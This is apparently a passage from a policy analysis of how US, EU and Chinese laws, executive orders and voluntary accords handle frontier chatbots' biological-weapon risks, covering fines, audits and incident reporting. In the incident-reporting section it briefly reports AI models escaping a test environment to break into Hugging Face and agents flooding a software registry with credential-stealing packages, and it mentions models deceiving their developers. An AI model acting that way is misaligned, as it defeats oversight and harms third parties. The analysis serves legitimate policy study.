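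The laws do not let a developer excuse an answer because a rival's chatbot already gives it, since other foundation models don't count when judging whether information is already available. Otherwise, companies competing for the same biologists could each cite the others' lax standards. The EU's Code has no general exclusion for public information. Its test is whether a model makes weapons much easier to obtain, which covers a chatbot that assembles scattered public facts into usable help.

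### China

China comes closer to regulating chatbots' answers. Its *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services* (2023) make companies that offer chatbots to the public responsible for what the chatbots generate, and forbid content that endangers national security or promotes terrorism. Companies whose services could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and register their algorithms with the government.

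In 2024 China's national cybersecurity standards committee published test requirements with numerical targets. A company must keep at least 500 questions that its chatbot should refuse and at least 500 that it should answer. The chatbot must refuse at least 95 percent of the first set and no more than 5 percent of the second. The American and European laws have no similar limit on over-refusal.

However, the targets were not designed for biology. The questions that chatbots are meant to refuse deal mostly with political, discriminatory and otherwise illegal content, and biological weapons appear only in a general warning about longer-term risks. A regulator could write similar tests for biology, but a company could then train its chatbot to handle the kinds of questions on the test and neglect the rest. Holmstrom and Milgrom found the same problem with rewarding only measurable work. Publishing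 the hardest questions would also draw attention to the most dangerous subjects.

The table compares the main duties.

| Law | Who it covers | Main duty | Outside check | Maximum fine | Who enforces it | Private suits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act (fines since August 2026) | Developers of models above about 10^25 operations | Test for serious risks and reduce them | AI Office; independent evaluators under the Code | 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | European Commission | None created by the Act |
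| California SB 53 (2026) | Models above 10^26 operations; revenue above $500 million | Publish a safety framework and follow it | None required | $1 million per violation | Attorney general | Safety employees who suffer retaliation |
| New York RAISE Act (2027) | Same as California | Same, described "in detail" | None required | $1 million, then $3 million | Attorney general | No |
| Illinois SB 315 (2027; framework and audits 2028) | Same as California | Same as California | Independent audit every year | $1 million, then $3 million | Attorney general | No |
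| China's interim measures (2023) | Chatbots offered to the public | Prevent illegal content | Security assessment | Set by other laws | Cyberspace regulator and other agencies | Users can complain to regulators |

### A reason to promise less

The American laws legally require a developer to follow its own plan, which gives the developer a reason to be careful about what it promises. If a company promises to check every biology conversation with a classifier and the classifier stops working for an afternoon, the company has broken its promise and may be fined. If it had promised only to apply "appropriate safeguards", it would be hard to say what counted as a violation.

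A larger fine can lead a company to choose vague wording over a precise promise, as an example with invented numbers shows. The precise promise is worth $4 million a year to the company because customers and officials trust it more. Each year, the company has a 10 percent chance of breaking the promise by accident, which would cost it $20 million in bad publicity plus the fine. If the fine is $1 million, the expected cost is 10 percent of $21 million, or $2.1 million, so the company makes the promise. If the fine is $50 million, the expected cost is $7 million, so the company chooses the vague wording.

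Raising the fine would therefore make developers follow their safety plans more carefully, but it would also make them promise less in those plans. To prevent the second effect, a legislature has to set a minimum standard for every plan. The states' minimum is mostly a list of subjects that a plan must cover. A developer has to explain how it decides that a model is dangerous, but it can meet that requirement even if it sets the threshold for danger very high.

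European law is less open to this tactic, because Article 55 requires developers to reduce serious risks whatever they promise in their plans. The Code also requires the "state of the art" in several places and defines it as going beyond best practice, so developers could not easily lower the standard by all agreeing to do less. Much still depends on whether the AI Office has enough biologists and engineers to recognise a weak plan.

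Anthropic's rewrite of its Responsible Scaling Policy may be an example of a developer promising less. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the company's pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). The new policy relies more on published safety roadmaps and risk reports.

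Anthropic's explanation was that if careful developers stopped while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace, and the careful ones would lose their ability to do useful safety research. On this view, the old promise had become harmful to safety, at least when no competitor would make it too.

The evidence linking this change to California's law is weak. The law had taken effect less than two months earlier, which fits the theory that developers promise less when their promises are enforceable. But Anthropic's argument about competitors would apply just as well without the law, and a possible $1 million fine can hardly have mattered much to a company of its size. Anthropic had also published a separate compliance framework for California in December 2025 and described the Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary.

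Companies may more naturally respond to these laws by keeping two documents. A company can put what it is certain to do in the document that the state enforces, and its more ambitious aims in the other. It would still have to be careful with the second document, because California bans misleading statements about catastrophic risk wherever a company makes them.

### What the fines are worth

The state fines are tiny compared with the revenue of the companies they cover. OpenAI's annualised revenue passed $20 billion in 2025, according to Sherwood News's *OpenAI’s ARR reached over $20 billion in 2025, CFO says* (2026). At that rate, a company takes in $1 million, California's maximum for one violation, about every 26 minutes, and the $3 million that New York and Illinois can charge for a repeat violation about every 79 minutes. Reuters' *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source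 says* (2026), which relies on one unnamed source, puts Anthropic's annualised revenue at the end of July above $65 billion, or $1 million about every eight minutes.

The EU's maximum fine rises with a developer's turnover. For a developer with $20 billion in turnover, it is $600 million, or 600 times California's maximum for a single violation. The €15 million alternative sets the maximum only for developers with less than €500 million in turnover. It can be severe for them, since a company with €100 million in turnover could be fined 15 percent of that amount.

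In the earlier example, the developer would add its safeguards only if they saved it at least $35 million a year in expected fines. If the safeguards made a $600 million European fine 3 percentage points less likely, they would save only $18 million, so they would have to make it almost 6 points less likely. Under Illinois law, the developer would have to be certain of avoiding 13 maximum fines to save the same $35 million. The penalty clauses do not explain how to count violations, so a court might treat a long failure as one violation or as many.

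State fines also differ from those in the example, where a regulator fined companies for inadequate safeguards. In California, a developer cannot break the law by failing to install a particular safeguard it never promised.

The Commission's power to remove a model from the European market may worry developers more than the fine. If a company with $20 billion in revenue earned a fifth of it in the EU, each month off the market would cost it about $333 million in sales, so two months would cost more than the maximum fine. But the Commission might hesitate to take a chatbot away from millions of people and businesses over a risk it could not clearly demonstrate. It also has to keep fines in proportion to the violation, so few developers are likely to pay close to the 3 percent maximum.

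### Publication and audits

The best defence of the state laws is that they work mainly through publication. Once a developer has published a plan, journalists, customers, investors and its own staff can compare it with competitors' plans and with what the company does. In the example about promises, bad publicity cost the company $20 million and the state fine only $1 million. The fine may matter more as official confirmation that the company broke its promise than as a punishment.

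Publication can also make it harder for developers to lower their standards quietly. When Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, outsiders could compare the old policy with the new one and criticise the change. Anthropic had published both voluntarily, but a California developer that makes an important change to its legally required framework must now publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The legislature noted that the major developers already published frameworks, but that some companies did not report consistently or fully enough. A law can at least make those companies report as the others do. The leading companies would have to do very little extra to comply, which may help explain why OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the Illinois bill, as the Daily Herald reported.

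Developers may remove details from their published documents to protect public safety or trade secrets. They often have good reason to do so with biological tests, because a precise account of what a model can do and where its safeguards fail would help an attacker. The public therefore sees the least detail about biological risks, even though those are the risks on which it would most like to check developers' claims.

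The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires every large frontier developer to hire an independent auditor each year, starting in 2028. The auditor must have experience with experts in the safety of frontier models and be able to see all the materials it reasonably needs, including parts the public cannot read. Neither company may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer may not make payment depend on the result. The developer then publishes the auditor's report with sensitive details removed. According to a California State Assembly committee analysis, an earlier draft of California's SB 53 would have required similar audits from 2030, to give the young auditing industry time to grow.

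The law firm Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the audits as part of a broader move from relying on developers' own reports to independent verification. Independent checks should make it harder for a company to claim safeguards it does not have. But the developer chooses and pays the auditor, who may want to be hired again the next year and so has some reason to be lenient.

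The auditor has to report whether the developer substantially complied with the law and assess the company's internal controls, but does not have to judge whether the safeguards are strong enough. A developer that promised to investigate every suspicious biology account within a day but took two days in a few cases could receive a worse report than one that never promised to investigate.

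## Voluntary agreements, government testing and limits on access

Governments can also pressure developers without passing a law about chatbots. A president can order agencies to collect information, officials can ask to test a model before its release, and companies can make voluntary commitments to try to avoid stricter rules. The US federal government has relied mainly on these methods. They can take effect within weeks, but the next president or an unwilling company can end them just as quickly.

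### The 2023 order and its repeal

In 2023 seven AI companies promised President Joe Biden's administration that they would test their systems before release, partly with independent experts. The administration's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* lists biosecurity among the most significant risks the tests should guard against.

Biden followed this with an executive order, an instruction from the president to federal agencies. The order (Federal Register, 2023) directed the Commerce Department to make developers of powerful models report what they were training, how they protected the weights from theft, and how the models performed in red-team tests, in which testers try to provoke dangerous behaviour. Until the government wrote its own guidance on testing, developers had to hand over the results of any tests they had run on whether a model made it easier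 for people outside governments to develop, acquire or use biological weapons.

The duty covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations, a threshold that California, New York and Illinois later adopted. The threshold was a thousand times lower, at 10^23, for models trained mainly on biological sequences, presumably because a specialised model can be dangerous at a much smaller size.

Reporting was compulsory because the order relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives presidents powers over private industry for national defence. But the reporting rules only required developers to provide information, not to add safeguards or delay a release, whatever their tests showed. At first the rules did not require biological tests either, so a company that had run none had no results to report and still had a financial reason not to run them.

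President Donald Trump revoked the order on his first day in office in January 2025 (Mondaq, 2026), so Biden's reporting duties lasted less than fifteen months. Three days later he signed *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), which set out a policy of promoting the industry. Developers have probably learned that a duty created by one president may not last past the next election, which gives them less reason to build expensive compliance systems.

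### Testing before release

Trump returned to the subject in 2026, after models such as Anthropic's Claude Mythos proved able to find and exploit serious software flaws by themselves. On 2 June he signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, that told agencies to create a classified test of hacking ability and a voluntary arrangement for examining the most capable models. Participating developers give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.

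The order does not mention biology. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models it covers, based only on how well they can hack. A model that was mediocre at hacking but excellent at guiding a beginner through laboratory work would not be covered.

The order also attaches no consequence to a bad test result. It states that its testing provisions may not be read as authorizing mandatory licensing or approval of new models. Officials who found a serious danger could warn the developer and ask it to wait, but the order would not stop the company from releasing the model.

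A government that depends on companies to volunteer has to offer terms they will accept, and companies had some influence over the terms of this order. Trump had planned to sign a broader version on 21 May but postponed it, reportedly after calls from his former AI adviser David Sacks and other technology leaders (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*). The May draft would have allowed the government up to 90 days of access, while some in the industry wanted 14, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

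### Who tests for biological danger

The federal body most likely to test AI models for biological danger is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), a small centre within the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology. Steph Guerra, now at RAND, built up the government's capacity to test models for national security risks while at the institute.

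The centre is in a weak position to do this work. It receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, and has no permanent head, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). One director lost the job within days of being hired in April, and the next resigned after a few months. The centre has stopped publishing its research, and two former officials said its staff had recently been asked to report informally to the White House. Critics worry that political pressure could alter or mute its findings, including those on biological weapons. Others think closer ties to the president could bring the centre more money and attention.

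A recent chemistry project illustrates what such a centre can contribute. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes a set of 600 questions that Scale AI developed with the centre. The questions are realistic, with answers that could serve good or bad purposes, and experts rated how serious the danger was. Scale tested roughly 30 leading models, which answered about half the questions correctly, while the best answered about 67 percent correctly. Models usually answered even when they recognised that a question was dual-use. Scale's researchers had expected models to refuse more often when the risk was high and the benefit low, but found no such pattern. The same kind of test could show whether models handle biology any better. It would also be harder to satisfy with a simple filter, because the questions do not sound alarming.

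Britain has put more money into biology specifically. Hindustan Times reports that the country's AI Biosecurity Lab is part of a £165 million National AI Biosecurity Initiative, and that Google DeepMind plans to work with the lab and give it trusted access to its leading Gemini models and specialised scientific models. If OpenAI and Anthropic add the full £200 million to the government's £100 million, two thirds of the lab's money will come from developers whose products it is meant to stop from helping an attacker.

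This resembles the problem with auditors whom developers choose and pay. A lab that expects more money and access from companies has some reason to avoid embarrassing them. But the companies have knowledge and models that the government could not easily get elsewhere. The lab's independence will probably depend on details such as whether the companies can withdraw their funding early and whether its scientists can publish unwelcome results.

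### The case for secret and flexible tests

Governments have good reasons not to publish biological tests in full. The hardest questions would point attackers to dangerous subjects, and a list of those that got past a model's safeguards would be even more dangerous. Publication also makes the tests less reliable. Max Fenkell of Scale told FedScoop that models learn widely distributed tests, so the government needs questions they have not been trained on. Officials can also write better questions if they draw on secret intelligence about real weapons programmes, which they could not do if the questions were published.

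Voluntary testing also has an advantage, because companies have less reason to avoid it. In the earlier example, a company avoided a $2 million test because a bad result would have forced it to install safeguards. If a bad result doesn't require the company to act, the test costs it only $2 million, and the government's goodwill may be worth more than that. The company may also be more open with testers who cannot fine it. But the public benefits only if the company fixes the problems they find.

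Much more than the questions is secret under the June arrangement. The administration completed the arrangement by early August (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*), but more than a month later it had not published the terms. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that neither the government nor the companies had to release the results or disclose which companies had taken part. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, volunteered that his company had submitted its Astra model, and called the process "productive".

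When companies can choose what to disclose, the public will hear mostly about reviews that went well. A company that cooperates fully also has trouble proving that it did more than a rival that submitted an old model for a day of testing. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues that the public should not have to accept what AI produces solely on trust in institutions. The government could publish which models it tested, what kinds of danger it looked for and whether the developer fixed the problems, which would meet much of this objection and give attackers little help.

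### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 Google, Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed an accord with Trump. According to the Czech news site iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026), they agreed to set up teams to monitor their models' capabilities with strong internal controls, work with independent auditors, and create an independent committee to oversee the teams. Trump called the accord morally binding, but it has no legal force.

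The following week Trump announced a task force, the Super Intelligence Force, to coordinate federal policy on AI. The director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission lead it (Ruberry, 2026, *Trump unveils AI task force*). It began work in mid-October with a 120-day timetable and told companies to report incidents (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). On 3 December its members met the signatories and agreed on dates, which CNA (2026) published in a Reuters report.

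| Date | What the companies agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety; announce a process for introducing technical controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards in place; aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance |

These were the accord's first official deadlines. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes Semafor's view that they added "heft" to it. They also show how quickly a voluntary agreement can move, since the companies are due to hire auditors at least a year before Illinois's compulsory audits begin. But the published commitments do not specify what an auditor must examine or what the minimum standards must contain, so each company can largely decide for itself.

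The White House's December statement mentions biosecurity only briefly. Under it, technical controls are to monitor models in areas "including cybersecurity and biosecurity", so that the models do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways. Reuters shortened this passage, but *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, quotes it more fully. The four commitments that iDNES.cz lists do not mention biosecurity.

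That purpose is a much better fit for a model that breaks into a computer network than for one that helps a user make a weapon. A chatbot that answers a dangerous biology question for a paying customer has not accessed anything unexpected. A company could therefore introduce controls that match the statement's wording and leave its biology filters unchanged. The signatories may well intend something broader, and most already have safeguards against biological misuse, but the accord adds little pressure to improve them.

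### When a promise becomes expensive

A company that signs an accord like this gains goodwill from officials who buy software and decide whom to investigate, and it can tell customers that it takes safety seriously. If enough companies sign, Congress may also decide that a law is unnecessary. That benefit goes to the whole industry, so it gives any one company little reason to keep its promises.

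An example with invented numbers shows why a company might break voluntary promises. Six companies face a possible law that would cost each of them $100 million a year. If they all keep a set of promises, which costs each company $20 million a year, the law becomes 30 percentage points less likely. Each company then saves $30 million on average and comes out $10 million ahead. If one company quietly stops keeping its promises, it saves $20 million, but the law becomes 5 points more likely, which costs it $5 million on average. It is therefore $15 million better off than if it had kept them. If all six reason this way, none of them will keep the promises.

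Auditors can help, because a company that expects to be caught breaking the accord also has to consider the risk to its reputation and its standing with the government. Publicly claiming to keep the accord while breaking it could be illegal, since the Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive their customers, but this would not apply to a company that openly withdrew.

A company's promise is harder to keep when safety suddenly costs much more than usual. If the auditor found that a new model's biology classifier was unreliable, and repairing it meant a two-month delay and $300 million in lost sales, the $30 million benefit in the example would cover only a tenth of the loss. The promise costs little and changes little in an ordinary year, but the company has the most reason to abandon it when it would protect the public most.

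Panjabi (2026), in *I served as the White House’s top biosecurity official*, argues that voluntary safeguards are not enough and that governments need clear triggers for action before a crisis. For example, companies and officials could agree in advance that if a model makes novices much better at certain harmless laboratory tasks, its developer will not release it until outside experts have checked the safeguards. Such an agreement is easier to reach before anyone knows whose model will be delayed. But a developer can still abandon a trigger it agreed to, as Anthropic abandoned its pledge to pause development.

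Voluntary agreements work best when developers expect binding rules if the agreements fail. In 2026 federal officials have made that threat only weakly. Trump has repeatedly rejected calls to slow AI development, and the June order disclaims the power to require approval of new models. Congress and the states are more likely to impose a binding rule.

### The FRONTIER Act

The main proposal in the U.S. Congress is the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in the House in July with four other members. It would turn many of the accord's promises into legal duties and place the heaviest duties on the largest companies.

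| Developer | Threshold | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier | A model trained with more than 10^26 operations | Publish a report on each new model; report serious incidents |
| Large | Also more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years | Publish a safety framework and follow it; hire an auditor every year; register with the government |
| Very large | Also more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years | Undergo continuing assessment by a licensed outside organisation |

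The bill's definition of catastrophic risk closely follows the states' definition, including the exclusion for information that people could easily find elsewhere. On biological weapons, however, the bill covers help that "is not publicly available", while the states refer to expert-level help. This could weaken the rule by strengthening a developer's argument that it does not cover a chatbot that merely combined published facts.

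The registry would be public. To train or operate a frontier model, a large developer would have to file a statement identifying the company and its main owners, and each day without one could cost it $10,000. Other violations of the reporting and framework rules carry a maximum penalty of $1 million a day. In the earlier example, safeguards were worth buying only if they saved the developer $35 million in expected fines. A 35-day violation could cost that much if the authorities were certain to catch it.

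Developers would have to report a serious incident to the government within 72 hours, and to the police within 24 hours if it put people in immediate danger. Serious incidents include the theft of a model's weights, loss of control over a model, and harm from a catastrophic risk. These categories would not clearly cover a case in which a user obtained dangerous biological advice but had not yet harmed anyone.

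The bill does more than the state laws to prevent weak promises. Commerce Department officials would set minimum requirements for every safety framework, so a developer could not protect itself by promising very little. Developers could still remove sensitive details from what they publish, but they would have to send the government the complete version, so officials could check biological evidence that the public cannot safely see.

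For the largest developers, the licensed organisation would also judge whether the safeguards were adequate, which Illinois's auditors do not have to do. It could lose its licence if a model it had approved proved too dangerous, unless it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate remedy. That risk gives it a reason to be strict, which an ordinary auditor hoping to be hired again may not have.

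However, the bill would treat safeguards as adequate if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Unlike most rules, this standard gives developers credit for cures and other useful research, but it could also let a very useful model pass without safeguards that are well worth having. In the earlier pandemic example, the chatbot without safeguards creates an expected harm of $1 billion a year. If its benefits were worth $5 billion, it would pass, even though safeguards costing $100 million would prevent $500 million of that harm. A better test would also compare the harm each further safeguard prevents with its cost.

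The bill would also let the secretary of commerce suspend or restrict a model, including its use inside the company, if he found an imminent catastrophic risk. The limits could last 45 days at first and up to 90 days under a final order. The June order includes no such power. The power might also make developers more reluctant to share alarming test results, since the government could use them to justify restricting a model.

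### Overriding state laws

In return for companies taking on these duties, the FRONTIER Act would override state laws on transparency, outside audits and incident reporting for frontier models. Its sponsors list California's, New York's and Illinois's acts among those affected. One set of rules would be cheaper to follow than three, and federal officials have access to intelligence about weapons that state attorneys general lack.

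The administration had already been trying to limit state regulation. In December 2025, Trump signed the executive order *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025). The Justice Department later joined xAI's lawsuit against a Colorado law on algorithmic discrimination, according to the law firm Pillsbury (2026). An executive order cannot cancel a state law by itself, so a general override requires an act of Congress. A bipartisan draft bill in June 2026 would have temporarily suspended certain state AI laws, and the FRONTIER Act took its central provisions from that draft.

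Neither had become law by 3 August 2026, when Steptoe's *Federal Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026) listed only one enacted AI statute, on sexually explicit images published without consent. In November the Associated Press still described the industry as largely trusted to police itself.

The order of these changes strongly affects developers' incentives. As introduced, the FRONTIER Act does not make the override of state rules depend on the survival of the federal duties. If a court struck down only the duties, the largest developers would escape the state rules without having to follow federal ones. An override on its own would also weaken the White House accord, because companies no longer facing state laws would have less reason to keep their voluntary promises.

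## Duties to report dangerous capabilities and suspicious users

A government can respond to a dangerous chatbot only if it learns about the danger, and the developer usually learns first. The developer may find that its model can help people make weapons, that its safeguards have failed, or that a particular user seems dangerous. Current laws require developers to disclose a fair amount about what their models can do, very little about safeguards that failed without hurting anyone, and nothing about suspicious users.

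### What developers must report now

Developers disclose dangerous capabilities mostly when they release a model. California requires them to publish summaries at that point, and New York will too, while signatories of the EU's Code send reports to the AI Office. California also requires developers to send its Office of Emergency Services a summary, normally every three months, of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. Signatories of the Code must update their reports if they later have good reason to think the risk is no longer acceptable, so the regulator should also learn of dangers they discover after release.

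Separate incident-reporting rules apply when safeguards fail. California gives a developer 15 days from discovering a "critical safety incident" to report it to the Office of Emergency Services. If the incident creates an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell the police or another suitable authority. New York's deadline is 72 hours, and reports will go to an office in its Department of Financial Services. Illinois's act also requires incident reports. The EU's AI Act requires reports to the AI Office "without undue delay", and the Code sets the deadlines at two days for a major disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for serious harm to someone's health.

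These deadlines matter less than the definitions of an incident, which mostly require harm to have occurred. Under the AI Act, an incident is serious if it directly or indirectly leads to death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; lasting disruption of critical infrastructure; or a violation of fundamental rights. The European Commission's guidelines add serious cybersecurity breaches, according to *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky*, an analysis by the legal research institute LawAI.

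California's definition is narrower. LawAI points out that three of its four categories require physical harm. If a foreign government stole a model's weights, the developer would not have to report the theft unless somebody died or was injured. Harm from a biological weapon counts only if it is large enough to meet the law's definition of catastrophic risk. The remaining category covers a model that deceives its own developer, which has little to do with a user seeking dangerous advice. If a chatbot helped someone poison a dozen people, a company that had signed the EU's Code would have to report it, but a developer in California probably would not.

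None of these laws requires a developer to report a user who merely seems dangerous. The EU's Digital Services Act requires online hosting services to tell the authorities when they suspect a crime that threatens someone's life, but it is unsettled whether a chatbot counts as a hosting service.

### A dangerous answer that hurts nobody

Suppose a developer's classifier stops working for an evening, and the chatbot gives a beginner expert help with a dangerous biological agent. The developer notices the next morning, repairs the classifier and bans the account. The beginner never acts on the help, so nobody is hurt.

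California and New York, whose definitions are nearly the same, would not require a report, because no harm resulted. The AI Act's definition also depends on harm, and the Commission's addition does not apply, because nobody broke into a computer. The developer might have to update its report to the AI Office if the failure undermined its reasons for considering the model safe, but it could argue that those reasons still hold because it fixed the problem quickly. The FRONTIER Act would probably not cover the case either.

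This is a serious weakness, particularly for biological risk. Officials can learn a lot about computer security from the many attacks that have already succeeded. Biological attacks are rare, so failures that hurt nobody are almost the only evidence of this kind that a government could collect before a disaster.

LawAI argues that developers should have to report any material increase in chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear risk, and that a court that considered the AI Act's purpose might already read it this way. Companies may prefer a narrower reading. In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and OpenAI told the AI Office. But it did not report an incident in May in which its agents flooded a public software registry with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' credentials. LawAI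 thinks legal uncertainty may partly explain why. Any such uncertainty would be greater for a chatbot conversation that led to no harm.

California may broaden its definition, since the governor has ordered state officials to recommend changes. LawAI proposes that developers report stolen weights and similar events even if no harm follows, along with any death or serious injury from a biological weapon to which a model materially contributed. The proposal would also cover near misses, including the beginner's conversation.

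### The AI Incident Reporting Act

The *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), or H.R. 9477, a U.S. House bill sponsored by Texas Republican Nathaniel Moran, includes near misses in its reporting requirements. The Commerce Department would have 180 days to decide which models could pose significant risks to national security or public safety. Developers of those models would then have to report certain discoveries to the secretary of commerce within seven days, or sooner if serious harm was imminent.

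One discovery a developer would have to report is a capability that could materially help people develop, acquire or use biological weapons, even if no user had found it yet. The model must help people who would otherwise lack the ability, and the resulting risk to national security or public safety must be serious. A model that only helped experts work slightly faster might not count, because they already had the ability.

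The near-miss rule applies when serious harm was reasonably likely and something other than the developer's safeguards prevented it. The bill's examples are a third party's conduct, a user's lack of capability or intent, and "other fortuity", meaning luck. In the example, the classifier had failed and only the beginner's inaction prevented an attack, so the developer would probably have to report. The developer could object that harm was never likely, since the beginner did not want to hurt anyone. But the bill treats a lack of intent as luck, which would make little sense if the rule excluded every case with a harmless user. If the classifier had blocked the dangerous part of the conversation, the near-miss rule would not apply, because a safeguard would have worked.

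The secretary could fine a developer up to $2 million per violation, and each day would count as a separate violation. Hiding an incident for 30 days could therefore cost up to $60 million. The table compares the bill with the laws.

| Text | Model can help make weapons | Safeguards failed | User seems dangerous | Dangerous answer, nobody hurt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Public summary at release; regular summary of internal risks to the state | Report only if the failure meets the narrow definition of an incident; 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | No duty | No report |
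| New York RAISE Act (2027) | Public summary at release | Similar definition; 72 hours | No duty | No report |
| EU AI Act and Code | Report to the AI Office before release, with updates | Report after serious harm or a serious cybersecurity breach; 2 to 15 days | No duty | Probably no incident report; perhaps an update |
| AI Incident Reporting Act (proposed) | Report to the Commerce Department; 7 days | Includes near misses; 7 days | No separate duty, but reports must include known suspects | Probably a report |

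In late August 2026, PolicyRisk's tracking page *AI Incident Reporting Act* listed the bill as introduced, with two Democratic cosponsors and no recorded votes. If this Congress ends in January 2027 without passing it, supporters will have to reintroduce it.

### Protecting the report but not the conduct

A company may fear that if it describes exactly how its safeguards failed, the description will be used as evidence against it. To reduce this fear, Moran's bill would exempt reports from public disclosure. Nobody could use a report, or material that the company created solely to prepare it, in a lawsuit or prosecution against that company. Federal, state and local governments also could not use the information to regulate the company or take enforcement action against it. But agencies could still use it to prevent or reduce a danger to the public, and the Commerce Department could use it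 to punish violations of the reporting duty.

The company would remain liable for the underlying failure if someone could prove it with information obtained independently of the report. If victims sued after an attacker used a chatbot's advice, they could not demand the report, but they could demand the attacker's conversations, the engineers' emails and earlier test results, because the company had created these for other reasons. Without this rule, a careless company could protect itself by reporting everything, and victims would lose their claims because of a document they had never seen. The rule should leave a company that reports in roughly the same legal position as if it had stayed silent.

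The shield could still weaken accountability in practice. Victims will ask for a chatbot's records only if they suspect it played a part, and they can't learn that from a secret report. The records may also be gone by the time they ask. LawAI wants California to make developers preserve evidence of an incident for five years, but Moran's bill has no such requirement. A state attorney general who learned from a federal report that a developer had broken its own safety framework would have to prove the violation with other evidence.

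It is also unclear how far officials could go to prevent a danger before a developer could accuse them of regulation. If a report described an unreliable biology classifier, officials could warn other agencies and press the developer to fix it. If they ordered the fix, the developer might argue that they had used its report to regulate the company, and a court would have to decide.

European law gives companies that report incidents weaker protection. Under the Code, a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, but the company can still be fined for what happened. LawAI suggests that the EU could create a safe harbour, a rule that protects companies from sanctions if they report, like the one in aviation. It also proposes a milder version, in which the AI Office would treat companies as acting in good faith if they report all their incidents, and would focus on monitoring them.

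### The advantage of not looking

A shield has less effect on incidents the company has not noticed. Under Moran's bill, the duty begins when a developer "knows, or reasonably believes" that something reportable has happened, so a company that rarely examines its biology conversations will have little to report.

Suppose a monitoring team costs $4 million a year and discovers ten near misses. Reporting each one costs $200,000 in staff time and, without a shield, another $1 million in expected fines and damages. Monitoring then costs the company $16 million a year, which a complete shield reduces to $6 million. But a company that does not monitor still pays nothing. The $2 million daily penalty does not change its decision, because it has no knowledge to conceal.

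LawAI recommends that California require reasonable procedures for detecting incidents, so that developers do not benefit from wilful blindness. In the example, the expected penalty needed to deter a developer from neglecting that duty would have to exceed $16 million without the shield, but only $6 million with it. A legislature that wanted to learn about near misses would therefore have good reason to adopt both the duty and the shield. A company could still look for incidents half-heartedly, as it could with compulsory tests.

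California's summaries of internal risks have the same problem. They cover only the assessments a developer chooses to make, so a developer can limit what the state learns by assessing its models less thoroughly.

Anthropic searched for biological misuse and published its findings even though no law required it to. A legal duty to search for misuse would therefore matter most for companies that are less worried about the risk or have less money.

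### The November advice on liability

The Trump administration has threatened companies and also offered them protection. Stan reported that in October 2026 the administration's Super Intelligence Force warned developers that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated". The task force also planned procedures for developers to tell the government about security breaches, hacks and jailbreaks, which are ways around a model's safeguards, according to UA.News' *President Trump's task force to commission report on AI risks*. A jailbreak can succeed without hurting anyone, so these procedures could reveal failures that the state laws miss. But the task force did not discuss new laws when it met, and nothing suggests that developers would face a fixed penalty for not reporting these incidents.

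At a meeting on 12 November, the task force turned to legal protection for companies affected by cyber incidents. News reports disagree about who would benefit:

- The Egyptian outlet Shorouk News' *توصية أمريكية لشركات الذكاء الاصطناعي على الإبلاغ عن حوادث الأمن السيبراني*, relaying Bloomberg, reported that officials wanted AI companies to disclose serious security incidents. They urged agencies to limit liability for cyber incidents for 12 months, with a possible extension.
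- CNA, carrying a Reuters report, described options for encouraging providers of critical infrastructure, such as banks and energy companies, to disclose weaknesses and attacks without fear of legal consequences. Reporting standards for AI developers were a separate subject at the meeting.
- Geller, in *White House task force says companies deserve liability relief for AI-fueled cyberattacks*, wrote that the task force was encouraging regulators not to punish companies whose defences AI had overwhelmed.

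Two of the three accounts describe relief for the victims of attacks. Geller also quotes reasoning about organisations that "only a short time ago had reasonable protections in place", which fits a hacked bank much better than the developer of the model that hacked it. The advice is therefore weak evidence that the administration wants to protect developers from liability for harm their models cause.

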